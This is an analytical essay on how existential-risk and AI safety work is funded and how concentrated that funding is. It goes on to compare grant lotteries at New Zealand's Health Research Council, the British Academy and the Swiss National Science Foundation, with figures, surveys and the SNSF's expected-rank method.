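# Lotteries, regranting, community votes and public money as ways to fund existential-risk work

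## Who funds existential-risk work, and why critics want other ways to decide

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. A small field of researchers, policy groups and training programmes works to lower these risks. Most of them have nothing to sell, so they depend on grants, which are gifts of money for a stated purpose. Grantmaking means finding people to fund, checking their plans and deciding how much to give.

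Much of the money comes from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) traced the movement to moral philosophy, early research on the long-term impact of AI, and a trend towards evidence-based giving among Silicon Valley's newly rich. Effective altruists rank causes and want the money to go to the top of the ranking, which led some of them to AI very early. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest funder in the field, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the subject seemed weird to most people ten years ago. He said the funder went ahead because an unlikely event with enormous consequences still deserved attention.

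### How concentrated the money is

Berger's organisation is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Smith, most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, came from the couple's fortune.

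The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, is a fairly good public count of who funds AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It was last updated on 1 November and lists thirteen funders. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Who stands behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
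| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
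| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and other donors | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
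| Sum of the listed amounts | | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient gave about 72% of the listed money in 2025, nearly seven times as much as Longview and almost twelve times as much as SFF. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026 because, although its giving is expected to more than double, the other funders' combined giving is expected to grow more than fivefold.

Both percentages are rough. Funders also give to each other, so some money is counted twice, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture much. The $409 million includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that money the 2025 share drops to about 67%. The 2026 figures are largely forecasts. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that $250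 million, Coefficient's expected share rises to 62%.

Coefficient's share also depends on which funders are counted. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, the year before the one in the table, so the estimate must count funding more broadly than Manifund's does. A broader count would probably lower Coefficient's share, but it would be hard to broaden it enough to make Coefficient an ordinary funder.

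Outsiders also have few funders they can apply to. Manifund shows no general application route at any of the five funders that expect to give the most in 2026, and those five account for 89% of the expected total. Coefficient runs open calls on set themes, but it usually finds its grants through its own research.

Figures for the other risks are less complete. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's biosecurity grants at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first two-thirds of 2026. These figures don't include grants from other funders.

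Nuclear risk has had the opposite problem. The MacArthur Foundation funded nuclear security work from the 1980s until it closed its programme. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that this field faced the most acute difficulties of all those the foundation was leaving, partly because it had so few other funders. A consortium that includes Longview has since tried to fill some of the gap. Its first round gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation. The consortium received nearly 500 applications, and the promising ones asked for over $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page. The grants therefore left about 92% of that amount unmet.

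### What the critics object to

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, attacked how the field thinks and partly explained it by the field's funding. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so both were writing about their own field. They listed its sources of money. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin backed a $25 million programme there. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. Open Philanthropy gave more than $14 million to the Oxford institute and $55 million to set up a centre on security and emerging technology. By 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy's database showed over $37 million for global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $196 million for risks from AI, not all of them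 existential.

Those last three sums total $332 million. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reprints the argument as a book chapter with the same figures, which are now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone.

Cremer and Kemp think the field's wealthy backers matter because of its dominant values, which the two call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the hope that technology will carry humans into a better, posthuman form of life with total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which he ties to technological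 maturity. On that reading, a billion peaceful and fair years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction by nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this odd.

The critics' evidence that the outlook is a minority one is suggestive at best. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of 760 respondents were men. Neither was a survey of existential-risk researchers or their funders. But the link between how existential risk is defined and how money is spent does not depend on these surveys. If people with different values disagree about which futures count as catastrophes, then deciding which risks to spend on is partly a choice of values, and a few donors and their staff currently make that choice.

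Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for involving more people. First, the future of the species concerns everyone. Second, according to theoretical work they cite, diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than less diverse groups of individually better thinkers. Third, ordinary citizens would probably veto extreme measures that a small circle might persuade itself to support. They want deliberative assemblies to examine the field's policy recommendations. They do not design a way of awarding grants, though Cremer's separate list of structural reforms goes further in that direction. They establish where the field's funding came from and that some donors also held advisory positions, but they do not trace any particular research result to a donor's wishes.

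More direct and more recent testimony about dependence comes from Jack Lewars, who advises large donors. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He proposes testing for over-concentration by asking whether anyone else could step in as majority funder if the main funder withdrew. For many Coefficient grantees, the answer is no. A single programme officer's questionable decision can then determine whether an organisation survives, and a scandal at the funder would hit all its grantees at once. Lewars discloses that he runs an advisory business and a small fund that would gain from more spread-out giving.

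Coefficient Giving largely concedes the point. It called itself and Good Ventures a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more worthwhile, and was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some. It also said that Good Ventures would not back some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, and that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety dollar. That estimate comes from a pitch to donors, so it is probably somewhat inflated. If it is accurate, relying on one funder leaves some much more cost-effective grants unfunded.

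Berger answered the democratic complaint in the interview with Smith, arguing that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case that would never win a majority vote and have no paying customers. AI safety in 2015 fits that description well, and a popular vote at the time might have given it nothing. The argument seems a sound defence of private money, but it gives much less reason to let one organisation spend most of it.

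### The source of the money and the seat of the decision

Reformers can try to change whose fortune or taxes pay for the grants, or who picks the projects. Changing one can leave the other unchanged.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, but the same staff still chose the grants. When Moskovitz pays into SFF and Lightcone Commons, outside evaluators recommend the grants, but the money still comes from his fortune. Grouping the table by source would therefore move those sums, roughly $34 million, into Moskovitz's column, which would raise the 2026 share only from 54% to 56%.

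Very few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving wrote in a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this money depends on a "tiny number" of advisers able to vet projects. A new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. By September, Coefficient had shortened its approval process so that a typical grant needs active consent from one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation.

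People disagree about whether so few people must decide. A commenter under the recruiting post, who has evaluated grants for SFF, pointed out that SFF takes on temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and SFF should stop. Coefficient's side replied that finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder takes far more time than judging applications, and that evaluators with more time and context might have turned down some of SFF's grants.

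### Harmful grants, and five questions for any alternative

In most charity, the worst a bad grant can do is waste money. Existential-risk work also carries downside risk, the chance that a funded project does harm and leaves the world worse off than if there had been no grant. Suppose a funder pays a laboratory to find out which mutations would let an animal virus spread between people, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The published results could bring vaccines sooner, but if someone uses them to build the virus, the grant will have helped cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If the good outcome has a 95% chance and a value of 1, and the bad outcome has a 5% chance and a value of −100, the average is 0.95 − 5, or about −4. Refusing the grant has a value of zero, so it is the better choice even though the project would very probably succeed.

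Spreading decisions across several funders can be risky because, when any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project gets funded. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the project gets funded 10% of the time with one funder and 41% of the time with five. Lewars acknowledges this risk but argues that a handful of professional funders who compare notes are hardly acting alone, while a sole funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. This argument works for five large foundations but is less reassuring for a hundred people who each have their own budget.

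Any alternative can be compared with the present arrangement by asking whose money it is, who decides, how much time and money it takes to run and to apply, what stops a harmful grant, and what is known about the results. Coefficient's money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and two staff members can usually decide on a grant. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for about every $13 million of expected 2026 giving. Applicants to its main open calls can wait up to three months for an answer. The main protection against harmful grants is the judgement of the few people who decide each grant.

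Coefficient Giving cites the results of grantees such as Redwood Research and the training programme MATS. The UK's AI Security Institute has adopted Redwood's methods for keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, and MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose these examples from its own portfolio, and they don't show how the projects it turned down would have done with the same money.

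## New Zealand's Explorer Grants: a lottery among eligible proposals

The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the government's main funder of health research, has awarded its Explorer Grants by a draw among eligible proposals since 2013. It was the first major government funder to do this, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). If chance decides among good applications, the winners and losers should be much alike, and researchers can compare them years later. Projects that a funder rejects on judgement are a poor comparison for the ones it funds, because the funder thought them worse.

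Explorer Grants pay for early ideas that might overturn how a field thinks, and such ideas usually lack the supporting data that the council's other schemes require. The council chose a lottery mainly to suit these proposals rather than to run an experiment. It thought scoring risky proposals with unpredictable results was difficult, and perhaps inappropriate, and it saw a draw as a fair and open way to choose among equally qualified ones. Later research on peer review, in which other researchers judge an application, gave some support to the council's doubts about scoring. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers of the same application agreed very little, and another in which reviewers' scores poorly predicted how much the funded projects produced.

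### From application to draw

The scheme is a funding lottery, which picks winners at random from the applications that have passed a quality check. Under the current guidelines, the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), applicants first submit a short application that names neither the researchers nor their institution. They get three pages to explain why the idea is transformative and two to explain why it is viable.

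Council staff check the format and confirm that an institution backs the project. Three members of an assessing committee of about a dozen researchers then independently judge the application online, without scoring or ranking it. They decide whether the idea could radically change what is known, whether the plan is workable within the term of the grant, and whether the research is likely to advance Māori health. An application needs a majority on all three criteria. None of the criteria covers whether the project could do harm, which would be a serious omission in a scheme for existential-risk grants.

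Every eligible application has the same chance in the draw. The council puts the applications in random order and offers money from the top of the list until the budget runs out. In the early rounds, staff did this in Excel, giving each application a random number and funding those with the smallest numbers first. The council's governing body still has to approve the result and takes government priorities into account, so the draw does not fully determine who is funded. A grant is worth up to NZ$150,000, or about US$100,000 at the exchange rate when Liu and colleagues wrote, and lasts up to two years.

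The rules have changed slightly. The early rounds had only the first two criteria, and before 2026 the committee could meet to discuss applications that its members disagreed on. Dropping the meeting should save the assessors time, but applicants now get no feedback from the committee.

The figures that Liu and colleagues give for the first seven rounds make it possible to work out how much the draw actually decided.

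| Round | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded | Chance of winning after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| All | 394 | 86 | 56 | 65% |

The panels rejected 308 of the 394 applications, or 78%, and the draw eliminated another 30. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for every application that passed, so the draw had no effect. The draw eliminated most of the passing applications only in 2013. The three people who read an application therefore affected its outcome much more than the draw did. How much power a lottery takes away from expert judges depends on the share of applications they pass.

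The scheme has stayed small. Liu and colleagues put it at 2% of the council's annual spending. For the 2026 round, the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* lists seven awards and the University of Otago lists eight, worth about NZ$2.25 million together. Those 15 awards alone come to about 2% of the council's 2025/26 research budget, which was NZ$107.6 million according to *Future of health research funding* (2026), a briefing from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. The projects include a study of whether breast screening works for women with lobular cancer, which ordinary mammograms can miss, and focus groups on letting young mental health patients help write their own clinical notes.

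Lucy Pomeroy, a council manager who co-wrote the survey, told Times Higher Education when it came out that the council wanted to use this kind of lottery for three other small grant types. The council's 2026 guidelines still describe the selection process for Explorer Grants as different from the one for its other contracts, so it doesn't seem to have adopted the lottery widely.

The government plans to abolish the council in 2028 and transfer its funding role to a new national board, Research Funding New Zealand, according to MBIE's *Transitioning health research funding from the Health Research Council* (2026). The council will keep running its rounds until then. MBIE's *Research Funding New Zealand* explains that the board will oversee plans that set the mix of funds and their criteria. The future of the draw will depend on those plans.

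### What applicants thought of it

Liu and colleagues emailed all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 of them (39%) completed the survey. Of these, 63% thought a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not, and the rest were unsure. For other kinds of grant, 40% favoured a draw and 37% opposed it. Several people accepted the draw only if the panel had first narrowed the pool to applications of similar merit. Ten suggested funding the outstanding applications outright and drawing lots among the other fundable ones, which is closer to the Swiss practice of drawing lots only near the point in the ranking where the money runs out.

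Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78% of the winners (18 of 23) approved of the draw, compared with 44% of those whom the panel had rejected (21 of 48). Only five people who had passed the panel and then lost the draw replied, three of whom approved, so the survey has very few responses from the people with the best reason to resent the element of chance.

Winners were also much more likely to answer (61%) than applicants rejected by the panel (24%). Support among the 2013–2018 respondents was 55%, but weighting winners, draw losers and panel rejects by their actual numbers among the people contacted lowers it to about 50%. Among the 2019 applicants, who answered before they knew their results, support was 74%. They are probably the better sample because 68% of them replied, although people with an application still under consideration may be inclined to think well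 of the scheme.

Three-quarters of survey respondents said the draw made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, 16% said they spent less and 5% said they spent more. This is disappointing for supporters of lotteries, who often argue that applicants will stop polishing their proposals once they know that luck plays a part. Most applicants probably spent as long as before because an application still has to persuade a panel before it can enter the draw. Liu and colleagues concede that lotteries may save time only where there is little or no peer review. Respondents' median estimate was ten days per application. If that was typical, the 394 applications took about 3,900 days of work, or roughly 70 days for each grant awarded.

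A survey of applicants can't show how the lottery affects research quality, and it leaves out people who didn't apply because they disliked the idea of a draw. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask the assessors whether making a yes-or-no judgement saved them time, which may be the larger time saving. The council sent out the survey and some of its staff helped write the paper, so respondents may have been more polite than they would have been to an outside researcher.

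### Using the draw as an experiment

The effect of a grant is normally hard to measure because funders try to pick the best people. If the winners later publish more, the money may have helped them, or they may have been more productive all along. To get around this, researchers often compare applicants who only just won with those who only just lost, assuming the two groups are about equally good.

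That comparison can still mislead. In a large study of this kind, described by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, researchers whose first application narrowly failed had a higher citation impact when they applied again than researchers who had won the first time. The rejected researchers probably tended to apply again only if their work had gone well in the meantime, so those who were struggling dropped out of the data. That would explain the result without rejection having helped anyone.

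A funding lottery provides a natural experiment, in which a rule or accident divides people into comparable groups without a researcher arranging it. Among applications that have passed the panel, a random number decides which are funded, regardless of talent, ambition or the quality of the idea. The funded and unfunded groups can still differ by chance, but not because somebody judged one better than the other. If researchers follow everyone who entered the draw, including those who never apply again, they also avoid the dropout problem.

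*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of the Explorer Grants lottery among 88 researchers, followed for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to almost 40% more. For citations, the ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive on the website of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre and described the study as a proof of concept.

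The study was too small to show that the grants did nothing. Some researchers publish far more than others, so with 88 people one group can easily look more productive by chance. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that winning would have had to raise publications by nearly 70% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few people would expect that from NZ$150,000. Because the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of people, detecting a 20% rise with the same reliability would take about eight times as many, or roughly 700 people.

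Researchers can't get those numbers quickly from New Zealand's scheme. When a round funds every eligible proposal, there are no losers to compare with the winners, and by 2019 only 30 applications had lost in the draw. The losers could also apply again or find money elsewhere, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Publication counts over less than four years are also an awkward measure for a scheme meant to produce an occasional breakthrough. If one project in fifty changed its field, a comparison of averages could miss it.

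Even with a bigger sample, comparing winners with losers would measure only the effect of getting the money, not whether a draw picks better or worse projects than a panel that ranks them. A funder could test that by having reviewers score every application in the pool, ignoring the scores in the draw, and checking later whether the high-scoring winners did better than the low-scoring ones. The Explorer panels give no scores, so their records can't be used for this test.

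### The British Academy's larger lottery

A British scheme comes much closer to the necessary size. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, switched its Small Research Grants to a draw in 2022. The grants cover research expenses of up to £10,000 over two years. Fellows of the Academy first decide whether each application is good enough to fund, and all those that pass enter the draw. The *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026* lists the applicant's track record among the criteria, so the assessors, unlike New Zealand's panels, consider who is applying.

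About 60% of applications to the British Academy pass the threshold, compared with 22% in New Zealand's first seven rounds, so much more of the selection is left to chance. In the 2025–26 round the Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed as before, more than 700 applications entered the draw and about a third of them won. A single round would then include about as many people as are needed under the rough calculation above.

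The clearest result so far is a change in who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants grew by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 19% of applications, up from 13%, and received 17% of awards, up from 11%. Black or Black British researchers submitted 4% of applications, up from 3%, and received 3% of awards, up from 2%.

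Almost all the improvement came from a change in who applied, although the Academy presents the draw as less open to unconscious bias. The Asian share of awards was two percentage points below the Asian share of applications both before and after the switch, and for Black applicants the gap stayed at one point. A fair draw can produce such a gap only by chance, so the remaining gap probably arises when the Fellows apply the quality threshold.

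Something other than the lottery might have brought in the new applicants. To check, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. If tighter university budgets, say, had pushed everyone to apply for more grants, applications for the fellowships should have risen too. Their study found that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. One of the three who ran the study worked at the Academy, but the comparison is much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count.

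The Academy hopes that applicants will spend less time on a proposal that only has to clear a threshold. If they behave like the New Zealand applicants, most won't, and a 70% larger pool will spend nearly 70% more time in total on each round. The Academy has since tightened its resubmission rules, so after the 2026 round an unsuccessful applicant must skip a full round before resubmitting the same proposal.

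Rejection may at least have become easier to accept. The Academy now tells applicants who passed the threshold but lost the draw that their application was fundable and that the money ran out. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the head of the Academy reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants.

Evidence on the research itself will take longer. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because grants last up to two years, and three years was too short to collect the outcomes. In 2026 a team at Oxford was still asking applicants for permission to track their past and future publications. The larger sample will help, but £10,000 for travel, research assistance and other expenses may change a career less than NZ$150,000 does, and detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample.

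## Switzerland's draw among near-ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) spends about a billion francs of public money a year on research in all fields. It ranks applications and draws lots only among those so close to the funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out, that its panels can't tell them apart. New Zealand's council and the British Academy instead put every application that passes a quality check into a draw.

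In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), Marco Bieri, who ran the foundation's pilot, explains why it used a draw. Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals near the funding line that the official criteria could not separate. Panel members in that position may bring in criteria unrelated to quality, or give too much weight to one that is related. With a draw, they don't have to argue over that final choice.

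Staff write the numbers of the tied applications on slips of paper, seal the slips in opaque capsules and draw the capsules one at a time from a transparent bowl. They film the draw and rank the applications in the order drawn. The decision letter mentions the draw, so an applicant who loses it learns that the proposal was good enough to fund.

### From scores to expected ranks

The harder problem is deciding which proposals count as tied. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposed a statistical method for this. The team included the foundation's statisticians and Matthias Egger, then president of its research council.

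Funders often rank proposals by their average score, which can mislead. Panel members sit out some votes because of conflicts of interest, so a proposal may get a low average only because a strict member graded it and a lenient one did not. The average also doesn't show how easily slightly different votes could have reversed the order.

The model splits the score y that assessor j gives to proposal i into four parts:

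yᵢⱼ = ȳ + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here ȳ is the average of all scores, and θᵢ is the proposal's quality, in points above or below that average. λᵢⱼ is the assessor's strictness or leniency on that proposal. It can vary a little between proposals around the assessor's personal average, which is negative for a strict assessor. εᵢⱼ is noise. When several panels grade parts of the same round, the model adds a fifth term for the panel.

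Only the scores are known, so the model estimates the rest with a Bayesian method, which starts from loose assumptions and updates them with the scores. One assumption is that about 95% of assessors are, on average, within one point of neutral on a six-point scale. The result for each proposal is a range of plausible qualities, some more probable than others.

A computer can then pick one plausible quality for every proposal, rank them, and repeat this thousands of times. A proposal's average position over all these rankings is its expected rank (ER):

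ERᵢ = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of Pr(θₖ ≥ θᵢ)

A proposal's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. If one rival is certainly better, a second has an even chance of being better, and the rest are certainly worse, the expected rank is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Heyard and colleagues also use the simulated rankings to calculate a 50% credible interval for each proposal's rank. If the model is right, this interval has a one-in-two chance of containing the true rank. They set a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. The foundation funds a proposal if its whole interval is better than the line and rejects it if the whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals include the line go into a draw for the remaining places, unless there is enough money for all of them.

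### Six proposals and two grants

Suppose six proposals compete for two grants, and the model has estimated their quality, as shown in the table. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For simplicity, the example treats the errors as independent, though in practice they are correlated because the same people grade many of the proposals. The difference between any two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 points.

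Proposal B is 0.05 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, ahead of C, so there is a 43% chance that C is actually better. A has a 99% chance of being better than B, D has a 30% chance, and E and F have almost none. B's expected rank is therefore 1 + 0.99 + 0.43 + 0.30 = 2.72. There are two grants and B has the second-best expected rank, so the provisional line is also at 2.72.

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | 50% interval | Result | 80% interval | Result |
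|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | 1.01 | 1 | Fund | 1 | Fund |
| B | +0.30 | 2.72 | 2–3 | Draw | 2–4 | Draw |
| C | +0.25 | 2.93 | 2–4 | Draw | 2–4 | Draw |
| D | +0.15 | 3.34 | 3–4 | Reject | 2–4 | Draw |
| E | −0.60 | 5.03 | 5 | Reject | 5 | Reject |
| F | −1.10 | 5.96 | 6 | Reject | 6 | Reject |

With the 50% interval, A gets one grant, and B and C draw lots for the other. With an 80% interval, D joins the draw. D's chance of a grant rises from zero to one in three, and B's and C's each fall from one in two to one in three, although nobody has learned anything new about the proposals.

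The example also shows why it is odd for this model to lead to a draw. B has about a 47% chance of being among the best two, compared with 35% for C and 18% for D. A funder who believed those figures and wanted only to back the best proposals would give B the grant. A draw between B and C would pick a top-two proposal only 41% of the time, and a draw among all three only 33%. More generally, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that for a funder with a complete probability model, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a draw.

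So the Swiss draw needs a justification that doesn't depend on it finding better projects. One is that the funder doesn't trust the model enough to act on a gap of 0.05 points, which is reasonable when the scores come from a handful of people using a six-point scale. Goldberg and colleagues base their method, MERIT, on that kind of distrust. It treats proposals with overlapping intervals as impossible to order, and sets each proposal's chance of a grant to make the selection as good as possible under the least favourable true ranking. The foundation also has a practical justification, which is that a panel that doesn't draw lots will probably go on arguing. Heyard and colleagues think that long arguments over near-equal proposals increase the risk of bias.

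### The method on two real rounds

Heyard and colleagues worked out what their method would have recommended in two funding rounds from 2020. The first was the February call for Postdoc.Mobility, a scheme that sends young researchers abroad for up to two years. Five panels received 181 applications and discussed the 79 that were neither clear winners nor clear losers. In the humanities, social sciences and biology panels, there was a clear gap between proposals at the funding line, so the method recommended no draw. In medicine, it recommended funding five proposals and drawing two more from the next four. In the panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, it recommended funding four and drawing two more from the next four. Eight applications, or 4% of those submitted, would have gone to a draw.

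The second round was much larger, with 353 project proposals in mathematics, natural science and engineering and enough money for 106. Goldberg and colleagues reran the Swiss rule on these data, and the percentages they reported work out at 99 proposals funded outright, 13 in a draw for the last seven places and 241 rejected. If the foundation had followed the ranking, the upper seven of the 13 would have won. With a draw, about three of the 106 grants would on average go to proposals from the lower six instead.

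The evidence that the model ranks proposals well comes from a simulation. Heyard and colleagues generated 500 panels of ten assessors, each grading 50 proposals whose true order was known. Ranking by simple averages gave a mean squared error of 4.3, and their preferred model cut this to 3.7. The typical error is about two places either way, so the gain is small. The result supports the corrected ranking but has no bearing on whether to draw lots afterwards.

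### How much the interval decides

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a "political choice" because lotteries are controversial and a narrow interval keeps the groups small. The statistics don't require that width, so a funder that wanted to decide more applications by lot could widen the interval and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

Goldberg and colleagues show that the size of the draw can depend heavily on how the intervals are built. For the 353 project proposals, they built the intervals another way, filling in each missing vote first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. This raised the share of proposals in the draw from 3.7% to 26.9%, or from 13 proposals to about 95.

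The new interval put about seven times as many proposals in the draw, but it changed most applicants' chances only slightly. Only about 19 proposals were now certain of a grant, which left 87 grants for the 95 in the draw. Each had a 92% chance, and about eight would lose, compared with six under the original rule. The number rejected without a draw fell only from 241 to 239. The new interval mostly gave a small risk of missing out to some 80 proposals that had been sure of a grant, and it did almost nothing for weaker or stranger ones. The number of proposals in a draw can therefore be a poor guide to how much the draw decides. The criticism holds, since the choice of interval does set the amount of chance, but a critic also needs to ask who gains from a wider one.

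Under this rule, a bigger budget can also lower some proposals' chance of funding. On the same Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chance from 75% to 52%. The extra grant moves the funding line down by one proposal, to a point that falls within more proposals' intervals, and all of those proposals get the same chance in the draw. Applicants whose chances fell would have a fair complaint. MERIT, a more principled design, has the same fault, and on the Swiss data it would put 12 proposals in the draw rather than 13, so using it would have changed very little in this round.

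### The pilot and what followed

The foundation tried the draw in the Postdoc.Mobility scheme from 2018 to 2020, before it had the statistical method. Bieri, Roser and colleagues studied the August 2019 round in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (2021). Two panel members scored each of the 134 applications. Based on those scores, the panels funded 37 and rejected 30 without discussion, and discussed the other 67. A panel could ask for a draw if it couldn't decide on an application near the funding line. Panels did so for eight applications, or 6% of the total, and four won.

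Bieri and colleagues also simulated a cheaper procedure without panel meetings. It ranked applications by reviewers' average scores and drew lots when the funding line fell among applications with the same average. With three reviewers, 14% of applications would have gone to a draw, and with two, 17%. This suggests that panel meetings spend much of their time breaking ties in the scores. Dropping the meetings for the two 2019 rounds would have saved 31 hours of meeting time and about $91,000, more than half the cost of evaluation. The draw makes this procedure workable, but the saving comes from cancelling the meetings, which the SNSF's present rules keep.

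The real panels funded 29 of the 48 women who applied, while the simulated procedure would have funded 27 or 25, which complicates the argument about bias. Bieri and colleagues think the panels may have taken the shortage of women in some fields into account, though the difference is only a few people and could be chance. If they are right, the panels were using their discretion near the funding line to serve a policy the foundation favours, and a strict draw would have prevented that along with any prejudice.

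Some panel members worried that the draw would damage the foundation's reputation or undermine selection on merit, but Bieri told Trentacosti that they came to trust it more with experience. Applicants asked a few technical questions and raised no objections. The lack of objections is weak evidence of approval, since nobody surveyed the applicants and very few had lost a draw.

In March 2021 the foundation allowed draws in all its schemes. *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021), a news story in *Nature*, reports that the foundation used a draw that month for 9 of 278 proposals (3.2%). It also reports that lots decided all 82 mobility fellowships awarded in a 2020 round. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the pilot allowed draws only for proposals near the funding line.

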